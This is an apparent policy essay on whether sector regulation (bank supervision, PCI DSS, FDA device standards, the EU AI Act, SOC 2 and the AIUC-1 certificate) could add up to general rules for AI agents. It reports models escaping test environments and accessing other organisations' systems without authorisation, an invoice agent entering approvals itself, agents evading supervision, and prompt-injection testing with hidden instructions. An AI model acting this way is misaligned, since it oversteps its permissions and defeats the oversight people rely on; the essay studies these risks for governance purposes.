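Much of what an examiner would check on an agent is policies, processes and documentation. If an agent that processes invoices could lose $5 million in a bad year at a bank with $10 billion in capital, the loss would be 0.05% of capital, which is hard to call material. The examiner could still make an observation, but a matter requiring attention (MRA) would be difficult to justify on financial grounds alone. An MRA would be easier to justify for an agent able to send hundreds of millions of dollars in wire transfers. Breaking the law can also lead to an MRA, though the OCC has proposed dealing with merely "technical" violations in other ways.

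The new rule may change less than it appears to. The American Action Forum, a think tank that sees examiner overreach as a real problem, warns that the shift could remain "largely theoretical" unless supervisory culture also changes. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

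This evidence gives premise 5 qualified support. SR 11-7 shows that a non-binding text can change how banks work when examiners have strong powers to back it. The November framework will probably lead banks to keep better records on their agents, since records are cheap to keep and examiners will ask for them. It is less likely to make a bank accept an expensive limit on a useful agent, unless the agent could do serious financial damage. The framework is only a month old, so there is no evidence yet of how examiners use it.

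The history is also some evidence against premise 4, that authorities borrow their technical texts. The agencies wrote SR 11-7 and its replacement themselves. In the summary and pillars of its framework, the OCC builds on its own guidance and refers to no outside technical standard.

### Treasury's version of the NIST framework

In February 2026 the Treasury Department released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which it developed with industry by adapting NIST's general AI framework to financial firms. It has 230 control objectives, and a firm's answers to a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI determine which ones apply. A small bank that is trying out a chatbot therefore has far fewer to meet than a bank that uses AI throughout its business.

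Treasury's framework is much closer to something an auditor could use than the OCC's sixteen components are. But it is voluntary, it covers AI in general, and Treasury's policy staff do not examine banks. (The OCC is formally part of the Treasury but supervises banks independently.) The framework would gain force if banks used it to prepare for examinations. A bank might answer an OCC examiner's question about testing by showing how it meets the framework's relevant objectives. If enough banks did this, examiners might come to expect it, and banks would be following NIST's text without any regulator having required it.

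### How bank rules reach agent suppliers

Many banks will buy their agents instead of building them. The bank remains responsible for what a bought agent does, and the three agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships describes how it should manage the supplier. The guidance covers planning, checking the supplier before signing, negotiating the contract, monitoring performance and ending the arrangement. Like the model guidance, it is not binding.

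Suppose a bank buys the invoice agent from a small software company, which rents a language model from a large AI developer. The bank's examiners want to know how the agent was tested, so the bank asks the software company, which may have to ask the developer. Contracts can pass the bank's obligations on to these suppliers. For example, the bank might require the software company to report security incidents within a day, and the company would need a similar promise from the developer.

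Tolomia reports that bank examiners have started asking whether AI vendors and their subcontractors are held to standards comparable to the bank's own, and whether the bank could leave a vendor whose system has been compromised. Under the Bank Service Company Act, federal regulators can also examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, as if the banks performed them themselves. It is less clear how far that power extends to a model developer with no direct contract with the bank.

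The chain has two weak points, one of which is the bank's limited access to information. In the April guidance, the agencies acknowledged that a vendor may not give a bank the code, data or methods behind a conventional model, and an AI developer is unlikely to share more. The bank can still test the agent on its own invoices, but the developer might replace the model the following week.

The other weak point is that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, according to the American Banker piece. If a bank pays $300,000 a year for an agent that sends $2 million to a fraudster, the vendor would owe at most $300,000 and the bank would bear the rest. Insurance may not help, because insurers have been able to use standard exclusions for generative AI since January. Because of the cap, the vendor has less reason than the bank to make the agent safe. A large bank might negotiate a higher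 cap, but a small one probably has to accept the standard terms.

### PCI DSS, a standard enforced by contract

A standard can bind an industry without a regulator. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) protects card numbers and related data. A council founded by Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies maintains it, and it applies to businesses of every size that store, process or transmit card data. A few US states, including Nevada, refer to it in their laws, but contracts give it nearly all of its force.

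The card networks require banks that process card payments to ensure that their merchants comply. The banks put this duty into their contracts with merchants, and merchants pass it on to suppliers that handle card data for them. Large merchants generally need an outside assessment every year, while small ones fill in a questionnaire. If a merchant fails to comply, the network can penalise the bank, which recovers the money from the merchant. A merchant that refuses these terms can't take cards.

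Merchants can go to court, but only after paying. After a data breach at the retailer Genesco, Visa collected more than $13 million from Genesco's banks, and the banks took the money from Genesco under their contracts. Genesco had to sue Visa in 2013 to try to get it back.

PCI DSS already affects some agents. For example, a shop's customer service agent might look up card records to issue refunds. Version 4 of the standard requires businesses to limit application and system accounts, as well as human users, to the access they need. An assessor could therefore ask why the refund agent can see full card numbers. But the standard protects only card data. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop loses money without necessarily breaking any of the standard's requirements.

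PCI DSS is stronger evidence for premise 5 than most guidance from regulators, because the card networks control access to card payments, which merchants can hardly do without. It also applies to shops and restaurants that no financial regulator supervises, as premise 6 predicts. It shows that a gatekeeper can enforce a standard, but because the card networks are private companies, it does not show that a sector regulator will do the same.

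### Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Other financial centres combine guidance and law in different ways, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent.

Singapore's approach is closest to the old American one. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that explicitly cover agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The OCC, by contrast, gives less weight to technical sophistication. The Authority's guidelines are not legally binding, but how well a firm observes them can affect the Authority's assessment of the firm's risk, whereas an OCC examiner may not criticise a bank merely for departing from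 guidance.

The United Kingdom relies more on existing duties and individual responsibility. Besides the FCA's November approach to agentic AI, the UK has a senior managers regime, which lets regulators act against an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the part of the business they are responsible for. An executive whose career is at risk may take an agent's permissions more seriously than one who only has to approve a policy.

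The European Union has gone furthest in turning expectations about technology suppliers into law. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers digital services generally, so it can cover an agent that a bank buys as online software. Banks must include certain terms in their supplier contracts, including inspection rights and an exit plan when the service supports a critical function. European authorities also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Act sets no test for how an agent should behave, but a European bank that wants to inspect its agent supplier can cite a legal requirement, while an American bank can rely only on guidance and its bargaining power.

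## Official recognition and the medical device precedent

Bank regulators mostly write their own guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices, relies far more on standards from outside bodies, because Congress has required it since 1997 to recognise suitable ones. A company can use a recognised standard to meet some of the legal requirements for selling a device. Some AI agents in hospitals count as medical devices, so this system applies to them too.

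Suppose a company has built an agent for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much warfarin can cause fatal bleeding and too little can lead to a stroke, so patients have regular blood tests and a doctor adjusts the dose. The agent reads each test result and the patient's record, books the next test and works out a new dose.

### How FDA recognises a standard

FDA's duty to recognise standards comes from section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified in the U.S. Code under *Performance standards*. The agency sets out its procedure in *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (FDA, 2020). Under a hypothetical Dosing Agent Standard, for example, a company would run its agent on 1,000 simulated patients, and the agent would pass if it gave an unsafe dose to no more than two of them.

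1. **Request.** Anyone can ask FDA to recognise the standard. The request names the types of device it should apply to and gives scientific, technical or regulatory reasons.
2. **Review.** FDA's technical and clinical staff evaluate the standard. According to FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*, its staff also help to write standards, so some reviewers may already know the text well.
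3. **Decision.** Within 60 days, FDA must recognise all, part or none of the standard and publish its reasons. It generally refuses if the methods are scientifically unacceptable or technically infeasible, or if they conflict with the law or with standards it already recognises.
4. **Publication.** FDA adds the standard to a public database with a recognition number, and companies can use it from then on. A formal notice in the Federal Register follows later.
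5. **Declaration.** A company that wants to use the standard certifies that its device meets it. The company can't depart from any requirement that FDA has recognised.
6. **Withdrawal.** FDA can withdraw recognition when a new edition comes out or when the standard is no longer appropriate. Devices already on the market stay legal, but new applications can't rely on the old text.

FDA can recognise part of a standard. For example, if it accepted the use of simulated patients but considered two unsafe doses too many, it could recognise the test method alone, and each company would have to justify its own results.

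When a new edition of a standard replaces an old one, the FDA may accept both for a while. It can shorten or skip this transition if the change concerns an urgent health problem. That could happen if the test's simulated patients had leaked onto the web and language models had learned the right answers.

The FDA considers only voluntary consensus standards for recognition, so it probably could not recognise NIST's overlays and incident practices in their current form. A standards body would first have to turn them into a consensus standard.

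### What a declaration saves, and what it leaves to prove

Under the U.S. Code, FDA has to accept a declaration unless the company's data fail to show conformity or the standard doesn't apply to the device. According to FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), declarations typically reduce the documents a company must submit and may shorten the review. How much they help depends on how precise the standard is. The examples in the last column are invented.

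| What the standard contains | What FDA expects besides the declaration | Example for the warfarin agent |
|---|---|---|
| A test method and a pass mark | Normally nothing | Run these 1,000 patients; at most two unsafe doses |
| A test method only | The company's own pass mark and a summary of results | Run these 1,000 patients and count the unsafe doses |
| A pass mark only | Supporting documents | At most two unsafe doses per 1,000, by any sound test |
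| Neither | A complete test report | Identify and control the risk of unsafe doses |

FDA can still ask for the underlying data at any time. A false declaration is illegal even if the company made it by mistake.

With the full Dosing Agent Standard, the warfarin company wouldn't have to argue with FDA about how to test doses or how many errors are too many. It would still have to show, for example, that doctors can use the agent's screen without mixing up patients, and that an attacker can't change the agent's instructions. FDA judges the application as a whole, and it may want clinical studies that no standard covers.

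A company may also ignore the standard and submit other evidence. FDA gives no figures for how much longer that takes, so it is hard to say how much force recognition has under premise 5. The table suggests that the force varies. A company that declines a precise test standard has to do real work that the standard would have saved. A broad standard saves less work because FDA wants to see the documents anyway, and the existing texts on agents are mostly broad.

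### ISO 14971, IEC 62304 and ISO 13485

Three standards cover much of the work of making a software medical device. The FDA recognises ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 but does not require them, while ISO 13485 is now part of US law.

Under **ISO 14971**, the risk management standard, the company lists what could go wrong with the warfarin agent, such as misreading a test result, opening the wrong patient's record or overlooking an antibiotic that strengthens the drug's effect. For each hazard, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then adds safeguards, such as blocking any dose change above 20% until a doctor approves it, and checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After launch, it collects reports and revises its estimates.

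The ISO 14971 risk management process covers ordinary mistakes, which the texts on agent security largely leave out. But the standard doesn't set the level of acceptable risk, so each company chooses its own. FDA uses ISO 14971 as an example of a standard too general for a declaration of conformity to be enough by itself, and recommends adding a summary report with test results.

**IEC 62304** covers how a company develops and maintains software. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. The warfarin agent would normally belong in the highest, Class C, because a wrong dose can kill. The company has to write down what the software must do, design and test it in documented steps, control every version and investigate reported problems. FDA's 2023 guidance on device software lets a company submit a declaration of conformity to IEC 62304 instead of describing these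 practices. FDA still wants to see the requirements, the risk assessment and the test results.

The standard has special rules for "software of unknown provenance", meaning components that the company didn't develop under the standard. A language model from an outside developer would probably qualify. The company has to specify what it needs from the component and check the supplier's published list of known faults. This works well for a database, whose faults are mostly reproducible bugs. It works less well for a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the patient notes that would lead the model to suggest a bad dose.

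**ISO 13485** covers quality management, including training, purchasing, complaints and corrective action. FDA replaced most of its own 1996 quality rule with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, which it incorporated by reference in a new rule that took effect on 2 February 2026. A device company can decline to use ISO 14971 and prove its case another way, but it is breaking the law if its quality system doesn't meet ISO 13485. FDA inspects companies itself and does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate as a substitute for inspection.

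The quality rule is the best evidence so far for premise 4, because FDA already had its own text and replaced it with ISO 13485. The rule also makes ISO 14971 harder to avoid. ISO 13485 requires companies to manage risk and refers them to ISO 14971 for how to do it, so a company that prefers another method has to explain it to FDA's inspectors. But none of this is a rule on agents, so a company could have an exemplary quality system and still let its agent prescribe without a limit.

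### Which functions count as a device

These standards matter to the warfarin company only if its agent is legally a medical device. US law looks at each function separately:

| What the agent does | Is it a device function? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Books the next blood test | No | It is administrative support |
| Shows the doctor test results and past doses | Generally no | It only displays medical information |
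| Recommends a dose to the doctor and gives reasons | No, if the doctor can check the basis independently | It supports a professional's decision |
| Tells the patient which dose to take | Yes | The exemption covers advice to professionals only |
| Changes the prescription itself | Yes | No professional reviews the decision |

The exemption for recommendations has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as records or published guidelines, and make its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

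In January 2026, FDA revised its decision-support guidance to be somewhat more lenient. FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now generally won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The last condition is hard to apply to agents because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the dose. The doctor could still compare the dose with the test results and a published dosing table, which may satisfy the condition. But a doctor who approves sixty doses in a morning might stop checking, like the clerk who has to click "allow" for every invoice. The exemption depends on what the company intends the software for, so the agent might remain exempt even if most doctors approve whatever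 it recommends.

A company can therefore stay outside FDA's device rules by having a doctor click a button, and then none of the three standards applies. This limits premise 3, because FDA has strong powers over devices but not over a hospital's use of software that isn't legally a device.

### How change control plans handle updates

A device company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety. Software that improves every few months could therefore need almost constant reviews. To address this, Congress let the FDA in 2022 approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the company later makes a change that the plan covers, in the way the plan describes, it doesn't need another review.

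A plan has three parts. For the warfarin agent they might look like this:

- **Description of changes.** The company will replace the language model with newer versions from the same developer.
- **Modification protocol.** Before each replacement, it will run the new model on 2,000 past cases. It will install the model only if unsafe doses stay below 0.2% overall and don't become more common in patients over 80.
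- **Impact assessment.** A new model might handle unusual records better but could also become more willing to exceed its instructions. The company explains how its tests would detect this.

If the new model gives six unsafe doses, the error rate is 0.3% and the company can't use the plan to install it. The company also can't use the plan to start dosing insulin, because that would change what the device is for.

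Change control plans address what happens when the model is replaced, which the cloud precedent barely covers. A vendor can replace the model in a FedRAMP-certified invoice agent without affecting the least-privilege control, whereas the warfarin company must show that the new model still doses safely. However, the plan works only if the company controls when the model changes. If the developer updates the model without notice, the company may not know that it needs to test the new version.

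Someone still has to choose the 2,000 cases and the 0.2% limit, and FDA has few existing standards to draw on. It does not appear to have recognised any standard written specifically for AI agents. Published guidance explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it isn't about agents and sets no pass mark. FDA also runs a programme that accredits testing laboratories so that reviewers can trust their results more readily, but the programme's guidance on individual standards concerns the safety of materials and electrical equipment. For now, each company that makes a clinical agent has to propose its own tests and persuade FDA that they are good enough.

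### The EU's presumption of conformity

The European Union gives standards a stronger legal effect. Under its AI Act, companies that provide "high-risk" systems must meet broad requirements in areas such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. For example, the Act requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't specify what an approval screen should show.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, points out that only harmonised standards have this effect. The EU's code of practice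 for general-purpose AI models does not, although the Commission describes it as a comparable compliance tool.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create the presumption either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation that runs the AI, whereas the European quality management standard, EN 18286, deals with risks to people outside it. A hospital supplier, for example, could manage its own risks well by insuring itself against lawsuits without making patients any safer.

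### Late standards and a later deadline

The Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023, as M/613. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, only EN 18286 had been published by October 2026. The others were still in development, although more than 1,000 experts were contributing and CEN and CENELEC had allowed six of the most delayed drafts to skip a final vote.

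The draft on human oversight, which matters most for agents, has also been split. In January 2026 a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight. In CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1 covers only logging. Oversight is now in Part 3, which was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. The risk management draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May. The work has been criticised for secrecy as well as slowness, and on 27 November the European Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

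The EU responded to the delays by postponing the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. AI in regulated products, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

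The postponement shows how much the AI Act depends on its standards. The FDA could review a clinical agent today without any standard for agents, because the company would submit its own evidence. The EU could in principle have done the same, since the Act lets companies prove conformity directly, but it chose to wait, partly because the standards weren't ready.

The EU can also be slow to enforce existing standards. When the Commission adopted new harmonised standards for medical devices, it gave companies five years to adapt, according to RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard*. That may be reasonable for the symbols on a label, but developers would probably release several generations of models during a five-year transition to a standard on AI agents.

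### One agent under two laws

In the EU, the warfarin agent would be a medical device even if it only recommended doses to a doctor. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that informs treatment decisions, and most such software needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. So the recommendation-only version, which can avoid FDA's device rules, would need outside approval in Europe.

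Because the agent needs that approval as a device, it also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers this settled by the political agreement on the Omnibus in May 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a narrower definition of "safety component", which can exempt AI that only assists users if its failure poses no health or safety risk. This exemption might cover a tool that books blood tests, but not one that calculates doses.

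Device makers had wanted to deal with only one law. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany but medical devices did not. The trade body would rather put the AI requirements into device law, which it says would avoid overlapping obligations and keep standards high (MedTech Europe, 2026). This may still happen, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where sector law takes the lead, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

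The requirements for medical devices and for AI overlap less than they appear to. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission asked for a quality management standard consistent with existing product standards. A company with an ISO 13485 system can therefore add the AI requirements to it instead of building a second system. Risk management is harder to combine, because ISO 14971 concerns harm to health, property and the environment, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The warfarin company would have to check both whether the agent gives safe doses and, for instance, whether it gives worse advice to patients whose records are in a second language.

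### What the European standards miss

Nannini and colleagues find that the European standards only partly address agents. The cybersecurity draft should cover access rights, and the oversight draft should cover agents that evade supervision. But the paper identifies three risks that the standards leave out:

- **Agents that delegate to other agents.** The warfarin agent might ask a second agent to summarise the patient's record. If the summary leaves out an antibiotic, the warfarin agent calculates the right dose for the wrong facts. It is then unclear whose assessment should have caught the problem.
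- **Memory that builds up between sessions.** Suppose the agent remembers that one doctor keeps raising its cautious doses. Over several months it starts to recommend higher doses to everyone, although nobody has updated it.
- **Tools that the agent finds for itself.** The agent might discover a new online service for checking drug interactions and start using it. The company never tested that service, and its operator may have no duties under the AI Act.

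More testing before an agent is sold would have limited benefit, because an agent with k tools that takes n steps can follow up to kⁿ different paths. With 10 tools and six steps, that is up to a million paths, and each can go differently for different patients.

Nannini and colleagues therefore want companies to enforce limits outside the language model. A model may not follow an instruction such as "never raise a dose by more than 20%", but prescribing software can reject any larger increase regardless of what the model outputs. For the same reason, the invoice agent's login should not be able to release payments.

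The paper's strongest conclusion is that a high-risk agent can't meet the AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. The Act allows changes that the provider planned and assessed beforehand, much as the FDA's change control plans do. An unplanned change that affects compliance may require a new assessment, and a provider can't know whether it needs one if it can't tell whether its agent has changed. In the warfarin example, the company would have to regularly save copies of the agent's memory and compare its recommendations with those from the original tests.

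When the paper came out in April 2026, only the quality management draft was public. Much of its account of the other drafts was inferred from the Act, and the drafts have since changed. The Omnibus has also postponed the high-risk rules, so an agent with untraceable drift isn't yet illegal on that ground. The three gaps still seem likely to remain, since they arise from how agents work rather than from the wording of a particular draft.

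### Who has to prove what

Before FDA allows a device on the market, the company has to show that the device is safe and effective enough, or as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. Meeting a recognised standard makes part of this easier, but the burden of proof stays with the company. If the warfarin agent meets every recognised standard and FDA still has doubts about its doses, the company has to resolve those doubts.

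In the EU, the presumption shifts part of the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose the Commission has cited the oversight standard and the warfarin company's agent meets it. An authority that considers the approval screen inadequate would have to show that the agent breaks the law despite meeting the standard. Without a cited standard, the company would have to show that its screen allows effective oversight.

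If the oversight standard covers approval screens badly, a company can follow it and get legal protection for a poor design. If the standard doesn't cover an agent's memory at all, the company gets no presumption on that point and has to prove its case as before. A vague standard could therefore be worse than none, especially if it appears to cover more than it does.

The two systems also differ in who checks compliance. The FDA reviews applications itself, although it exempts many low-risk devices. A European device company usually deals with a notified body that it chooses and pays. The French company PIP did so before its breast implants were found to contain industrial silicone. For most stand-alone high-risk systems under the AI Act, the provider does its own assessment, and an authority may not review it until something goes wrong.

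### Is the AI Act a counterexample to premise 2?

The AI Act is a partial counterexample to premise 2, which holds that no general statute sets detailed technical requirements for agents. The Act applies across sectors, and an agent easily fits its definition of an AI system. A recruitment agent, for example, will have to keep logs and allow human oversight even if no sector regulator acts.

It is only a partial one, because the Act leaves the technical details to standards that mostly don't exist yet and imposes its strictest requirements only on high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues classify an accounting agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also does something like assessing people's creditworthiness. The invoice agent could therefore pay a fraudster without violating any of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

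The Act may be a bigger problem for the argument's conclusion than for premise 2. DIN describes the oversight draft as "not specific to any particular sector". If the Commission cites it, hospitals, employers and schools in the EU could all use agents built to the same text, which no sector regulator chose.

Sector law can still adopt general AI standards. The Omnibus moves AI in machinery from the AI Act to the EU's machinery rules, which will have to include equivalent requirements. In the meantime, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery makers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity under the machinery rules. A maker of factory robots would then be following a general AI standard to satisfy a sector regulator.

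## Whether sector rules add up to a general rulebook

A bank, a hospital and a federal department can each impose requirements on the company that sells them an AI agent that handles invoices. A furniture maker that buys the same agent has no regulatory backing for such requirements, because no regulator examines how it pays its bills. Sector rules add up to a general rulebook only if they also shape the agent that the furniture maker gets (premise 6) and no general statute sets the technical details first (premise 2).

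### How a requirement leaves its sector

A flow-down carries a bank's requirements by contract to the agent's vendor, and from there to the vendor's own suppliers. The furniture maker benefits only if the vendor decides to change the product for everyone.

Security questionnaires can spread a sector's requirements to companies outside it. Before a customer signs a contract, its security team often sends the vendor a long list of questions, such as whether each agent has its own account and who can switch it off. A furniture maker can copy the questions a bank would ask, and a vendor with bad answers may lose the sale. Sigman (2026) reports in *What is AIUC-1?* that large buyers increasingly include AI governance in vendor evaluations, though Sigman's employer, the audit firm Schellman, earns money from that trend.

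A vendor with 300 customers often sends them a SOC 2 report to avoid filling in 300 questionnaires. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for these reports. Licensed independent accountants use the criteria to assess controls over an organisation's information systems, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report describes the design of the controls on a given date. A Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

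The security criteria mention least privilege and the separation of duties, so an accountant might object if the invoice agent's login can both prepare and release payments. The processing integrity criteria concern whether a system handles transactions completely and accurately, so they could cover an invoice the agent pays twice. But that category is optional, so a vendor with an unreliable agent can leave it out. The AICPA has proposed an update to the criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

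Mapping tables, also called crosswalks, let one piece of evidence serve several audits. A row might link NIST's two least-privilege entries, PR.AA-05 and AC-6, with the SOC 2 criterion on access. The vendor reviews its list of accounts once and shows the result to a federal assessor, a bank and its own accountant. The furniture maker gets some of the benefit without knowing about AC-6. However, a row shows only that the texts deal with the same subject, not that they are equally strict. Crosswalks are also little help with newer problems. A row on how often an agent may exceed its instructions would be nearly empty, because hardly any framework sets a limit.

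SOC 2 shows that a voluntary framework can become hard to avoid across the economy even when no statute requires it. It is weaker evidence that sector rules can become a general rulebook, because ordinary customers ask for SOC 2 and no sector authority had to adopt it first.

### A private certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt to do the same for agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to offer insurance, audits and certification (Fortune, 2025). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover agent-specific risks, including prompt injection and unauthorised actions, that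 Zeltser considers outside the scope of SOC 2.

According to Sigman, certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard, help the vendor fix what falls short, and then test the agent. For the invoice agent, they might send invoices with hidden instructions or try to get it to call a payment tool it shouldn't use. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year.

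The companies that hold the certificate sell very different agents. KPMG (2026) obtained it in August for its own platform after more than 900 tests, and names four other holders: Fin, Intercom's customer service agent; Harvey, which does legal work; Cursor, which writes code; and Lovable, which builds apps. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certification in May. BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, is the holder closest to the invoice agent. It announced its certificate on 18 November, according to Bramwell (2026) in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. No sector authority appears to have required any of these certificates.

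AIUC-1 is also gaining support from organisations that buyers already know. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) let certified companies add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public registry of cloud and AI suppliers. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the audit of a company's policies and operational controls, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation as an auditor. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the AICPA formed a partnership with AIUC in October. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 review for agents. The combined review could matter more than any single certificate, because buyers who already insist on SOC 2 might start asking for it.

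Two vendors with the same AIUC-1 certificate may have met quite different requirements. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so each vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A vendor could certify an invoice agent that only reads invoices and later sell one that pays them. The vendor also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, an arrangement Zeltser compares to credit rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rate. AIUC's founders reply that bad certificates would cost AIUC money through losses on the agents it insures. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict only if the policies are large enough for those losses to outweigh the income from certification.

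Insurance could also make the certificate harder to avoid. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures for its certificate. The company credits the certificate with allowing leading insurers to cover its agents' actions, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Other insurers can now exclude generative AI from ordinary policies, so a certificate may become the easiest way to get cover. If the furniture maker buys only from insured vendors and insurers accept only certified agents, the vendor needs a certificate to make the sale. Many cyber insurers similarly began to require multi-factor authentication a few years ago. There is little evidence yet that insurers in general require certificates for agents.

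### One product or two

Premise 6 depends on suppliers building one product to suit their most demanding customers. Microsoft's GCC High is a large counterexample from the cloud precedent. It exists because some government customers need more than the commercial version provides. Google likewise obtained its FedRAMP pilot certification for Gemini for Government, not for consumer Gemini.

Cursor falls in between. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras reports that 70% of the Fortune 500 use the product, so a change made for its strictest customers could reach many industries. Some safeguards apply by default and affect how the agent responds to insecure requests. Others are rules and checks that each organisation can set up, and the evaluators tested them in "a representative enterprise configuration". A freelance programmer who never changes the settings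 would get the default safeguards but perhaps not the others.

The same split seems likely for the invoice agent. Giving each agent its own account is mostly a design decision, and the vendor would gain nothing from a second version without it. Requiring a person to approve every payment is different, because the furniture maker may have bought the agent to avoid that. Suppose compulsory approval would drive away customers worth $100,000 a year. If a separate version without it cost $200,000 a year to maintain, the vendor would keep one strict product. But software companies can usually make approval a setting, which might cost $5,000 a year. The vendor would then turn it on for banks and leave it off for everyone else.

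Sector requirements are therefore likely to spread when customers hardly notice them, as with separate accounts, logs and narrower default permissions. Requirements that slow the agent down or limit what it can do are less likely to spread, even if they prevent the largest losses.

### What sector authorities can't reach

Sector authorities can reach the firm that deploys an agent much more easily than the developer of the model inside it. If the invoice agent sometimes enters a manager's approval itself, a bank can remove the access it needs to do so. Making the model attempt this less often usually requires more training, which is largely up to the developer. A developer with thousands of business customers has little reason to retrain its model because one bank's examiner is unhappy. Sector regimes will therefore tend to produce limits around the model but do little to change the model's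 behaviour, so a customer without those limits gets a model that still attempts the same things, and nothing blocks them.

Some agents fall under no sector regime. A consumer's shopping agent is subject to general consumer law, but nobody examines its permissions. Coding agents are partly covered, because a bank examiner can ask about the one the bank's programmers use. A games studio can use the same agent without answering to an examiner.

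The most worrying gap is inside the AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that one OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and was behind a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. These are among the most serious agent incidents on record, and no bank examiner, device reviewer or procurement officer was responsible for preventing them. The incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October are aimed at this kind of work, but they are voluntary.

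### Several rulebooks

Even where sector regimes do apply, their requirements may differ. Most differences only add expense, because a vendor can meet the strictest requirement. For example, if one customer wants notice of an incident within a day and another within a week, the vendor can notify both within a day. Crosswalks help here too, because they show which requirement is strictest.

Other differences are harder to settle. Suppose researchers find a new way to hide instructions in documents, and the model's developer releases an update that resists it. A federal customer may want the vendor to install the update within days, since attackers will soon use the trick. But the maker of the warfarin agent can't safely install it that quickly, because its change control plan requires 2,000 test cases before any new model. Both positions are sensible, so a supplier that serves both customers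 would have to run two versions of the model for a while, each under different rules.

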